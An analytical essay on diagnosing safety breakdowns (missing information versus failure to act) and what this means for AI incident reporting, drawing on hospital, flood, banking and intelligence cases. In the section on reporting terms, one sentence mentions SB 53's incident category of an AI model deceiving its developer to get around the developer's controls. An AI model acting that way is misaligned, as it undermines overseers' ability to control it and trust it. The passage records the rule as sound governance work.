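# Missing information or failure to act: how to diagnose safety breakdowns, and what it means for AI incident reporting

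## What it means to say that information was missing

Inquiries into accidents, attacks and natural disasters often conclude that somebody knew of the danger beforehand but the knowledge never reached the people who could have prevented the harm. They then recommend more information sharing, through reporting duties, common databases or liaison staff. In many cases, though, someone who could have helped already had the warning but misread it, lacked the authority to respond, or waited for someone else to act. These situations look much alike afterwards, because each leaves a warning on file and a harm that matches it, but they need different remedies. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, are now setting up reporting systems and face the same problem of diagnosis.

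### The chain from danger to prevention

A warning normally passes through six steps before it prevents anything:

1. Detect: someone notices the danger, or a sign of it.
2. Record: that person puts it in a form that others can find.
3. Pass on: the information reaches someone in a position to respond.
4. Interpret: the person who gets it sees how serious it is, and for whom.
5. Decide: someone with authority chooses a response.
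6. Act: people carry out the response while it can still help.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. People may pass on information by phone without recording it, and some interpretation happens at the start, because a person has to think a sign matters before writing it down.

Other schemes divide the same path into fewer stages. *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four components, ending with "preparedness at all levels to respond", and notes that a failure in one component, or poor coordination across them, could make the whole system fail. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman's article for managers, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*, has three steps, namely recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, who edited a 2024 book of intelligence case studies, use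 two categories, which Proctor (2025) explains in a review of the book, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat. In a Type B failure, policymakers do not act on the warning. Proctor adds that some of the book's cases are hard to sort. One reason may be that the two categories leave no separate place for an official who receives a warning but does not understand it. That official did not act, but a stricter duty to act would not have helped.

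Four terms describe the possible breaks. In an *information gap*, those able to prevent the harm lacked a fact that someone else held or could have obtained, because it was not detected, recorded or passed on. In an *interpretation failure*, the recipient had the facts but did not see what they meant. In a *failure to act*, an institution understood the danger well enough to respond but failed to decide on a response or carry it out. A *coordination failure* is a failure to act among several parties because their duties, authority or expectations of one another did not match. None of these terms covers a danger that nobody could have detected with reasonable effort.

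Most of this comes from the study of industrial disasters. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes an incubation period in which an organisation filters out warning signals or does not recognise them, and problems build up because nobody acts. *Barry Turner*, a review of that sociologist's work, lists reasons people miss or misunderstand such signals: rigid beliefs, insiders' disregard for outsiders' complaints, and "decoy" problems that draw attention away from a bigger one.

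### The counterfactual test

Documents alone often leave the type of breakdown open. The *counterfactual test* is the question whether the recipient could and would have acted differently, in time, had the information arrived. It splits into four smaller questions:

1. Did the information exist, or was it within reach of an ordinary check?
2. Would it have reached someone able to act?
3. Would that person have understood it?
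4. Would they have acted in time?

If the information never arrived and all four answers are yes, there was an information gap, and closing it would have prevented the harm. A no to the third question points to an interpretation failure, and a no to the fourth points to a failure to act. A no to the second may mean only that the usual route leads to someone without the authority, which a better route would fix, or it may mean that nobody had the authority, in which case no route would have helped. A related measure in decision theory, the *value of information*, is the expected improvement in outcome from learning something before deciding. It is zero if the information would not change any decision.

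In an invented hospital, nurses on Ward A discover that one model of infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, sometimes runs several times faster than that rate after a battery change. They lock away their pumps of that model before anyone is harmed, but tell nobody outside the ward. Three weeks later, a patient on Ward B gets an overdose from a pump of the same model.

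Suppose that a head nurse at this hospital may take any pump out of use. Ward B has spare pumps of another make, and its head nurse has withdrawn equipment on a colleague's word before. In that case, the information existed, the head nurse could have acted on it, "runs fast after a battery change" takes no expertise to understand, and three weeks was plenty of time. The failure was an information gap, because one message would have prevented the overdose.

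Suppose the same fault, silence and overdose occurred at a different hospital. Only the equipment office there may withdraw a pump. It had heard about the fault from Ward C a month earlier, and its engineers agreed that the pumps were dangerous. They were waiting for the purchasing department to order replacements, while purchasing was waiting for a formal request from them. The information existed, and if Ward A had reported it, the right office would have received and understood it, but nothing suggests that the office would have acted. This breakdown is a coordination failure, and passing on the information would not have prevented it. An inquiry that stopped at Ward A's silence would reach the same finding about both hospitals.

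Ward C's earlier report settles the fourth question here, because how people responded to a similar warning is usually the best evidence of how they would have responded to the missing one.

The answer also depends on who would have received the information. If a doctor on Ward B could have given the drug as tablets, then telling that doctor would have prevented the overdose, even if the equipment office could do nothing. Courts have faced the same complication. Michelle Himes sued Somatics, a maker of electroconvulsive therapy devices, alleging that it had not warned her doctor of permanent memory loss and brain damage. In California such a manufacturer owes its warning to the doctor, who then advises the patient. The federal courts found no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed this doctor's decision to prescribe. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024), writing for the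 California Supreme Court, held that this did not end the case, because Himes could still show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it. Somatics' lawyer also argued that the doctor had never read anything the company sent him, in which case the warning would have failed at an earlier step. The court left that point undecided.

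The standard refers to a "prudent person" because a patient's own account of what she would have done comes after the injury. This guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. But the standard can mislead when it is used for diagnosis. A prudent equipment office would have withdrawn the pumps at once, so by that standard the second hospital would seem to need only one more report. Someone choosing a remedy has to ask what the actual office would have done, given its habits and powers.

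### A case in which the types mix

Real breakdowns often involve several links at once. On 29 October 2024, floods around Valencia, in eastern Spain, killed more than 220 people. The regional government sent its general phone alert at 8.11pm, well over an hour after water had reached some towns. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, defended the government's response in a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald: "If we did not have the information, we could not act." Her claim that information was missing is mostly wrong, though part of it is right.

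The weather agency's red alert that morning and the repeated messages from river monitors through the day are evidence against the supposed information blackout, although none of them predicted the full extent of the flood. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, called the blackout "non-existent", according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* (DANA is the Spanish name for this type of storm). The emergency line took 2,438 calls between 5pm and 6pm alone.

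Yet emergency staff did not pass one important fact on to senior officials. The Poyo ravine, where most of the victims died, was overflowing from about 6pm. The river authority emailed a warning at 6.43pm. An emergency technician noted it in the computer system but did not forward it to any senior official, as he admitted in testimony reported in Ara's *The technician who validated the alert*. The officials were meeting in the next room, but staff "were not authorized to interrupt" them, according to Ara's *A senior emergency services official confirms that concern over the Forata reservoir*, and were swamped with alerts and rescue requests.

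The emergency centre was also partly responsible for its own information gap. Diari Valencia's *SAIH Operator* reports testimony from an operator at the river authority's data service that the Spanish government's office in the region rang about seven times that day for information, and the emergency centre never did. The data service had a rule of sending emails rather than phoning, and could not tell whether anyone had read them. The definition of an information gap includes facts that someone could have obtained, because an organisation that does not ask may truthfully say afterwards that it was not told.

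Officials also misinterpreted information they had. The deputy director of emergencies, Jorge Suárez, testified that his team had heard of incidents in the ravine from 5.30pm, but that attention stayed on a dam that seemed about to burst. The dam was a decoy in Turner's sense, though it was reasonable to worry about it, because its collapse would have endangered thousands and the water in the ravine had fallen since the morning. More information would not have prevented some of the delays. The committee first met at 5pm. It decided on a phone alert at 5.45pm, then argued over what the message should say. Pradas said that she learned only at 8pm that the alert system existed.

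According to Ara, the senior officials learned of the ravine's overflow after 7pm, and the alert followed about an hour later. If the 6.43pm email had reached their meeting immediately and they had acted at the same pace, the alert would have gone out at perhaps 7.50pm. In the town of Paiporta, where more than 50 people died, the mayor's street was flooding by 6.30pm, and a 93-year-old man drowned in his living room at around 7.30pm. An alert twenty minutes earlier might have saved people elsewhere, but officials had a better chance of saving lives that afternoon, by meeting sooner and ringing the river authority.

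The case is still before the courts. The Local's *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a court refused to put the former regional president, Carlos Mazón, on trial, finding no evidence of a legal violation. In October the investigating judge wrote that there were "clear indications" that Pradas and her deputy could have prevented deaths in one district. According to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026), the errors she identified include the officials not knowing what powers they had.

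### Why the diagnosis matters

Fixing an information gap requires reporting duties, shared databases, and people whose job is to ask for information. If the failure was one of action, the remedy is to give a named office the duty and authority to respond by a deadline. When several parties are involved, they need to agree beforehand who acts first. Interpretation failures fall between these two types, and the remedies are clearer warnings and recipients who know the subject.

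In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues apply this reasoning to armed conflict. They argue that forecasts seldom lead to timely action because mandates are ambiguous, triggers for response are unclear and accountability is scattered. They recommend set thresholds for action and response protocols that agencies share, but their paper is a policy essay and does not measure whether such thresholds work. They also point out that decision-makers already tend to demand more data before they act, so a new data system gives them a reason to keep waiting when the problem is a failure to act.

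Extra reports also take time to read, and Valencia's technicians missed the one that mattered while handling a large number of others. *The problem with incident reporting*, an article about healthcare, complains that "we collect too much and do too little". *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* analysed comments from 52 healthcare workers who saw shortcomings in how their employers processed reports. Their most common complaint, in 19 of 65 coded remarks, was that reporting rarely leads to change. Because these workers all saw shortcomings already, the figures do not show how widespread that belief is, but staff who hold it have little reason to file the next report. The opposite mistake, treating missing information as a failure to act, is harmful too. A strict deadline for the equipment office would not have helped the hospital where Ward A's nurses kept the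 fault to themselves.

### Terms used in reporting

An *incident report* is an account of a harmful or potentially harmful event that someone sends to a body responsible for responding. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *reporting threshold* is the severity or likelihood at which someone must report an event, so it determines whether near misses must be reported. What Ward A discovered had hurt nobody, so if the threshold had been actual injury, the nurses would not have had to report it.

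*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. There is no agreement yet on whether near misses count as AI incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events, while the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, which covers *frontier developers* (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), also mostly requires harm. It makes an exception for a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this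 behavior, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The *recipient* is the person or body that gets the report and is supposed to respond to it. Setting up an address for reports is easier than setting up a recipient in this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses countries' arrangements, therefore has separate criteria for whether an official reporting channel exists, whether it covers near misses, and whether the authorities have published any record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident.

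## Theory: when a warning changes what people do

The value of information puts a number on the counterfactual test. Someone has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, and before choosing they may see a signal, such as an incident report. The value of the signal is

E[max over actions of utility given the signal] − max over actions of E[utility]

where E means the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. In the first term, the person sees the signal and then picks whichever action now has the highest expected utility, so different signals can lead to different choices. In the second term, they have to pick one action for all cases. For someone who reasons correctly the difference is never negative, because they can always disregard the signal.

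### A worked example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's system contains a hazard. If the hazard exists and the company continues, the loss is 1,000. Pausing costs 50 and prevents the loss. Continuing costs 10 on average, which is less than 50, so the company continues. It would pause only if it thought the hazard was more than 5% likely, because 5% of 1,000 is 50.

Suppose the company now receives a report in 80% of the cases where the hazard is real and, by mistake, in 5% of the cases where it isn't. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 contain the hazard, and 80 of those produce a report. Of the 9,900 harmless cases, 495 also produce one. After a report, the probability of a hazard is therefore 80 out of 575, or 13.9%, and the company pauses. The 575 pauses cost 28,750, and the 20 unreported hazards cost 20,000. The average cost per case falls from 10 to about 4.9, so the reports are worth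 about 5.1 per case.

That value falls to zero if the company cannot pause, perhaps because nobody on duty has the authority. It then loses 10 per case, however accurate the reports are. The value also falls to zero if false alarms become too common. If 30% of harmless cases produce a report, the company receives 2,970 false reports along with the same 80 true ones, and the probability of a hazard after a report is only 2.6%. The company is then right to ignore the reports. If it paused at every one, it would lose 17.25 per case on average, compared with 10 if it had no reports. With these numbers, reports lose all their value once the false alarm rate passes about 15%.

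When one of the 80 real hazards causes a disaster, investigators will find an accurate report that the company ignored. This will look like a failure to act, even though ignoring the report was the company's best choice, because it could not tell that report from the thousands of others. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor described this difficulty as one of signals and noise. A duty to pause at every report would make things worse. A cheaper response would help. If preventing the loss cost 20 instead of 50, a probability of only 2% would justify acting, and even the poor reports would meet that threshold.

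The same arithmetic can also produce a real failure to act. Suppose that only 300 of the loss falls on the company and the rest falls on other people. A pause would then be worth its cost to the company only if the probability were above 16.7%. The good reports raise the probability to only 13.9%, so the company would continue even though it understands the danger. More accurate reports might change its decision, but so would making it liable for the whole loss.

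Economists have measured the value of information as an increase in expected utility and as a buying price, the most a recipient should pay for it. The two measures agree in this example because the company weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that, for an organisation that dislikes risk, the two measures can rank two departments' needs in opposite orders. It advises against using expected utility for such comparisons.

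### When penalties dilute reports

The example takes the false alarm rate as given, but the rules can raise it because people who send reports respond to incentives. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled how this happens when banks report suspected money laundering. In his model, a bank that monitors a transaction gets an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering, then decides whether to report it. The government decides how hard to investigate knowing only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot carry everything the bank knows about its customer. If the government prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. The bank pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

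A bank will therefore report even an innocent-looking transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it is larger than the cost of filing. Suppose that filing a report costs $50, that one innocent-looking transaction in 10,000 is money laundering, and that the government would uncover it one time in ten. If the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $10 per unreported transaction, and the bank reports only the transactions it suspects. Raising the fine to $25 million raises the expected fine to $250, and the bank then reports every transaction.

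In the model, the effect of fines depends on their size. If they are very low, the bank does not monitor transactions and reports none. If they are moderate, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious, and prosecutions are at their highest. If they are too high, it reports every transaction, and prosecutions fall back to where they were when it reported none, because the reports no longer show which transactions are suspicious. Takáts calls this rise and fall an "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue first rises and then falls with the tax rate. Fines that are too high are worse than no fines, because banks spend money on monitoring and filing and the government learns nothing from the reports.

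Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others less informative. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so they are more likely to catch a bank's omissions, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report.

His evidence from the United States fits the model but doesn't establish it. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that receives the reports, complained in 2005 that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But the prosecution figures end in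 2003, before some of the largest fines, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases after the attacks of September 2001. He also had no comparison group of banks under lighter pressure.

In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at banks that had an on-site inspection with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is good evidence that pressure on reporters does not necessarily ruin the reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, because his model also has a range in which more pressure helps, and because inspections differ from fines for failing to report. An inspector who reads a bank's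 files can also object to careless reports.

The result also depends on the limit on what a report can convey. If the sender can attach evidence that the recipient can check, such as a log or a faulty part, the recipient can tell strong reports from weak ones, and dilution should do less damage.

### When nobody wants to pause alone

The cases so far involve one recipient deciding alone. A coordination failure involves at least two, and a small game shows how it can happen even when everyone is fully informed about the danger. In the game, two AI developers each discover that a technique they both use is dangerous. Each can pause or continue. The table shows the payoffs for one developer, and the other faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

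| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both pause. A developer that pauses alone gets nothing, because it loses business and the danger remains. If p is the probability that the other pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above 2/3. Both pausing and both continuing are stable outcomes, called equilibria, because neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

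Now suppose that each developer has kept its discovery of the danger to itself and thinks there is a 60% chance that the other has made it too. A developer that doesn't know of the danger will carry on as usual. So even if each is certain that an informed competitor would pause, it cannot put the chance of a pause above 60%, and both continue. Each would have paused if it had been confident that the other would too, but an inquiry would find that both companies knew of the danger and did nothing, and it might conclude that neither cared.

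A confidential briefing may not solve this. If an official privately tells developer A that B also knows about the danger, A should still expect B to continue, because B hasn't been briefed and still thinks there is only a 60% chance that A knows. It is therefore in A's interest to continue too. Briefing B privately as well doesn't help if A is unaware of it. The developers need *common knowledge*, meaning that both know of the danger, both know that both know, and so on. The simplest way to create it is to tell them in the same room.

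*Common Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives an example of an announcement that changes behaviour even though it tells people only what they already know. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second. The announcement made a difference because, before it, neither could be sure that the other knew anyone was messy.

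Philosophers disagree about whether people ever have common knowledge in this full sense, with infinitely many levels. But in the pausing game, each developer needs to be only more than two-thirds confident, not certain, that the other will pause.

Common knowledge of the danger still doesn't guarantee that either developer will be confident the other will pause. "Both continue" remains an equilibrium even if they know everything about the danger and about each other. If each expects the other to continue, perhaps because the industry always has, both will continue and the expectation will prove correct. Continuing also carries less risk for each developer, because it yields at least 2, while pausing may yield 0.

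Talking is of limited help. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in games with this structure, a player who intends to take the safe option still gains if the other takes the risky one. Here a developer that plans to continue gets 3 instead of 2 if its competitor pauses, so it has a reason to promise a pause it doesn't intend to carry out. Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 1998). Experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) partly support him. Non-binding talk moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice, as both developers do here.

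The payoffs may also be worse than the table assumes. If continuing while the other pauses were worth 5, because the developer captured its competitor's customers, continuing would be best whatever the other did, and no announcement would change that. In such cases common knowledge can even guarantee failure. The encyclopedia retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help at harvest, but whoever gets help first has no reason to return it. Both understand this, so neither helps and both lose part of their crop.

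The remedy then has to change the payoffs. In the original game, a penalty of more than 2 for any developer that continued would make pausing the better choice, whatever the other did. A milder arrangement, in which neither pause takes effect until an inspector confirms that both companies are ready, would remove the risk of pausing alone.

### More watchers, less effort by each

People often respond to a missed warning by sending the next one to more recipients. If each of three recipients independently misses 10% of dangers, the three together will miss only one in a thousand. This assumes that each takes as much care as they would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the United States began adding guards at nuclear sites in response to the September 2001 attacks.

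Sagan described three ways in which extra guards can reduce security. Any one of them may be working for the attackers, and a single insider can defeat the whole force. Guards who know that others are on duty may leave the work to them, which he called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Of the three, shirking applies most directly to warnings. Psychologists found something similar in the smoke-filled room experiment, where people were slower to report smoke when others were present.

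*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models shirking. Several people watch for the same error, all of them suffer if nobody catches it, and each decides how much effort to make. Each added watcher makes any one person's slip less likely to matter, so everyone relaxes a little. Whether the group gets worse depends on how much effort it takes to miss fewer errors. Suppose each halving of a watcher's miss rate takes the same additional effort. If one watcher working alone would miss 10% of errors, two will each miss about 32% and three will each miss about 46%. The chance that everyone misses an error stays at exactly 10%, and the three together make no more effort than the one did. Extra watchers do some good if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and do harm if it takes less.

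The size of the effect therefore matters a lot, and nobody had measured it for guards. Sagan illustrated shirking with a force in which one guard alone is 75% effective and each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that slightly different assumptions give very different results. The table shows the calculated effectiveness of the whole force under three of the assumptions he compared.

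| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points off every guard | Each addition takes 15% off | Each addition takes 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the collapse to zero implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find the guards useless. He also pointed out that having more guards can increase their effort. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, insiders made security fall as guards were added, while shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem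 worse. Its assumptions came mostly from Sagan, so it shows that his argument is consistent, but the strength of the effect in real guard forces remains unknown.

### Dangers that build up unnoticed

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Barry Turner, the sociologist behind the idea of an incubation period, compared the public inquiries into three disasters to find the conditions under which large failures of foresight develop. In his account, the incubation period often lasts for years and consists of events that contradict what an organisation believes about its own safety.

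Turner restricted the incubation period to events that people did not notice or misperceived. He set apart incidents caused only by a poor response to a recognised warning, which he thought were more likely to be ordinary accidents. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, he added that by the time a disaster is ready to happen, so much has accumulated that "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". If so, an inquiry that focuses on the final mistake would miss most of the explanation.

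The earlier example shows why it matters that the signs are scattered. Suppose two offices of the same company each notice one odd event, and each event is four times as likely if the hazard is real. One event raises the probability of the hazard from 1% to 3.9%, which is below the 5% at which the company should pause, so each office is right to carry on. If the events are independent, the two together raise it to 13.9%, and the company should pause. A single conversation between the offices would prevent the loss. This kind of information gap is easy to overlook because neither office holds anything that looks like a warning.

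Turner's stress on beliefs adds an interpretation failure, in which people have the information but give it too little weight. If the company is convinced its system is safe, it might start from a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. Even when one person sees the same two events, the probability then rises to only 1.6%, and the company carries on. Sharing the information doesn't change its decision until a third event of the same kind raises the probability to 6%. An outsider who was less confident in the system, and started from 1%, would have paused after the second event.

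### Predictions that evidence could check

If the value-of-information formula describes how real recipients behave, better reports should prevent more harm where recipients can act and false alarms are rare, and should change little where recipients cannot act. A test of this prediction should count how often recipients did something different because of a report, since the number of reports received is a poor substitute. If harm also decreased where recipients could not act, that would suggest that reporting works in another way, for example because writing the report prompts the sender to fix the fault.

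Takáts's model implies that as penalties for silence increase, the number of reports that lead to a useful investigation should rise and then fall, while the total number of reports keeps rising. A regulator that publishes only the total cannot tell whether the number of useful reports has started to fall. The model also implies that a modest charge for baseless reports would leave recipients better informed. A regulator could try this charge with some reporters and not others.

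A good test for a coordination failure is to compare people who get a warning privately with people who get the same warning together. If people hold back because they lack common knowledge, those warned together should respond more often. If continuing is better for each person whatever the others do, both groups should behave alike, and the remedy is enforcement.

Researchers could test for shirking by adding a second checker and telling only half of the original checkers. If having backup makes people shirk, those who know should miss more, and those who don't should perform as before. Bunn suggested measuring how guards perform in forces of different sizes during the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk.

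Turner's model is the hardest to test because he built it from inquiries into disasters, and a search of a failed organisation's files will nearly always find odd events that nobody connected. The model predicts that such events are more common, or stay unexplained for longer, in organisations that go on to have a disaster than in similar ones that do not. It also predicts that outsiders who see all the signs together, without knowing the outcome, will recognise the danger more often than the insiders did.

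## Inquiries into intelligence failures

Intelligence services keep records of who sent a warning, who opened it and when, and official investigators can ask those people what they did next. Surprise attacks are therefore among the best-documented breakdowns. But the investigators know from the start which warning was correct, and some have a culprit or a reform in mind, so their conclusions need checking against the evidence they collected.

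### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, and officials in Washington expected war. On 27 November, the Navy sent a "war warning" to the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, but the message named places in Southeast Asia as the likely targets. The Army sent a similar message to its commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short. He prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. He told Washington about these precautions, and nobody there corrected him.

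Officials in Washington did not pass on all their intelligence to the commanders in Hawaii. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the request by early October, but neither commander saw it. Kimmel later testified that the intercepted messages would have radically changed his view of the danger.

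The US government investigated the Pearl Harbor attack at least ten times, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and reached different verdicts. A commission in early 1942 accused the two commanders of "dereliction of duty". The congressional Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) still faulted them but spread the blame more widely, and two of its senators dissented.

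Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, used the record of these hearings to argue for a different explanation. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote (quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*). Officials expected an attack but could not tell where, and the possibilities included Alaska, the Philippines and Malaya. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so its questions about Honolulu did not stand out then as they do now. Among later scholars, Richard Betts largely shared her view, while Erik Dahl put more weight on the precision of warnings and Amy Zegart on agencies' failure to reform themselves.

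The best evidence of how the commanders would have used the missing consulate message comes from the morning of the attack. About an hour before the bombs fell, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance, and headquarters waited for confirmation. Radar operators then saw a large formation of aircraft approaching, but the officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due from California. Neither warning led to an alert. However, the consulate message would have come two months earlier, and an officer who already thought of the harbour as a target might have understood the radar report.

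Wohlstetter's explanation fits Washington better than Hawaii. In March 1941, two air commanders in Hawaii described a surprise attack by carrier aircraft as the most dangerous threat to the island, so the idea was familiar. But Short believed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and the Navy believed that the Army was on full alert. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, listed dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Pearl Harbor was mainly an interpretation failure, but there was also a coordination failure between the two services and a smaller information gap.

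### The hijackers the CIA knew about

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000, the CIA had followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, which Hazmi also attended. It knew that month that Mihdhar had a US visa, and it learned in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have them put on the State Department watchlist used by visa and border officers until late August 2001.

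The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people read one or more of six cables about the two men's travel. Some were FBI officers on loan to the CIA. One of these officers drafted a message to the FBI on 5 January 2000, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. That day, a CIA officer told colleagues that the FBI had received the information. The Inspector General could not confirm this and found no sign that anyone had checked.

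Shelby (2002) pointed out in *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the March cable was marked "Action Required: None, FYI". According to the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that reported in 2004, several people in the CIA's Bin Laden unit opened the cable and did nothing. The officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur case had moved on to other work.

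For the FBI this was an information gap, but it arose because people at the CIA who had the fact did not see its importance or did not think it was their job to respond. A new duty to report would have added little, because the CIA had reminded its field offices, less than a month before the Kuala Lumpur meeting, of their duty to watchlist suspected terrorists. Liaison staff, another common remedy, were already in place and had read the cables.

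Richard Shelby, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, thought the CIA valued its monopoly on information more than stopping terrorists. He noted that the agency sent 1,761 names to the watchlist in the three months before the attacks and 4,251 in the three months after. This shows the CIA could have sent many more names before the attacks, but not how many of the extra names were useful. The Inspector General instead blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. That explanation fits the case of the two hijackers better, since an agency hoarding a valuable fact would presumably have used it.

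The CIA and the FBI had another chance on 11 June 2001, when staff from both met in New York. The FBI agents there were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the American destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. An FBI analyst showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur, but when they asked why the photographs had been taken, she did not know. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, but nobody asked him directly and he volunteered nothing. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

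### What the FBI did once it was told

The FBI's response in August shows what it might have done with an earlier warning. On 21 August, an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the March cable and immediately saw what it meant. The State Department watchlisted both men three days later, but they were already in the country. On 28 August, FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar and marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

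The New York office gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help, but the headquarters analyst wrongly believed that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work forbade it. The investigator replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The agent assigned to the search checked New York records and a hotel, and asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September. According to Shelby, another agent who searched the internet after the attacks found Mihdhar's address within hours.

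The counterfactual test gives different results for two recipients within the FBI. If the CIA had sent its cable to FBI headquarters in the usual way, the FBI might have responded just as slowly. But if the CIA analyst had told the *Cole* agents in June, they would probably have started looking at once, because they were already asking the right questions and one of them fought to join the search in August. They would also have had three months to search instead of two weeks.

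Finding the men might still not have stopped the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought watchlisting alone was unlikely to have prevented them, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other members could not enter the country. But it thought the FBI could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that their detention "could have derailed the plan".

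### The Phoenix memo and Zacarias Moussaoui

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended listing the schools, contacting them, discussing his theory with other agencies and seeking visa information on applicants. Headquarters staff decided that no follow-up was needed, and none of their managers saw the memo before the September 11 attacks.

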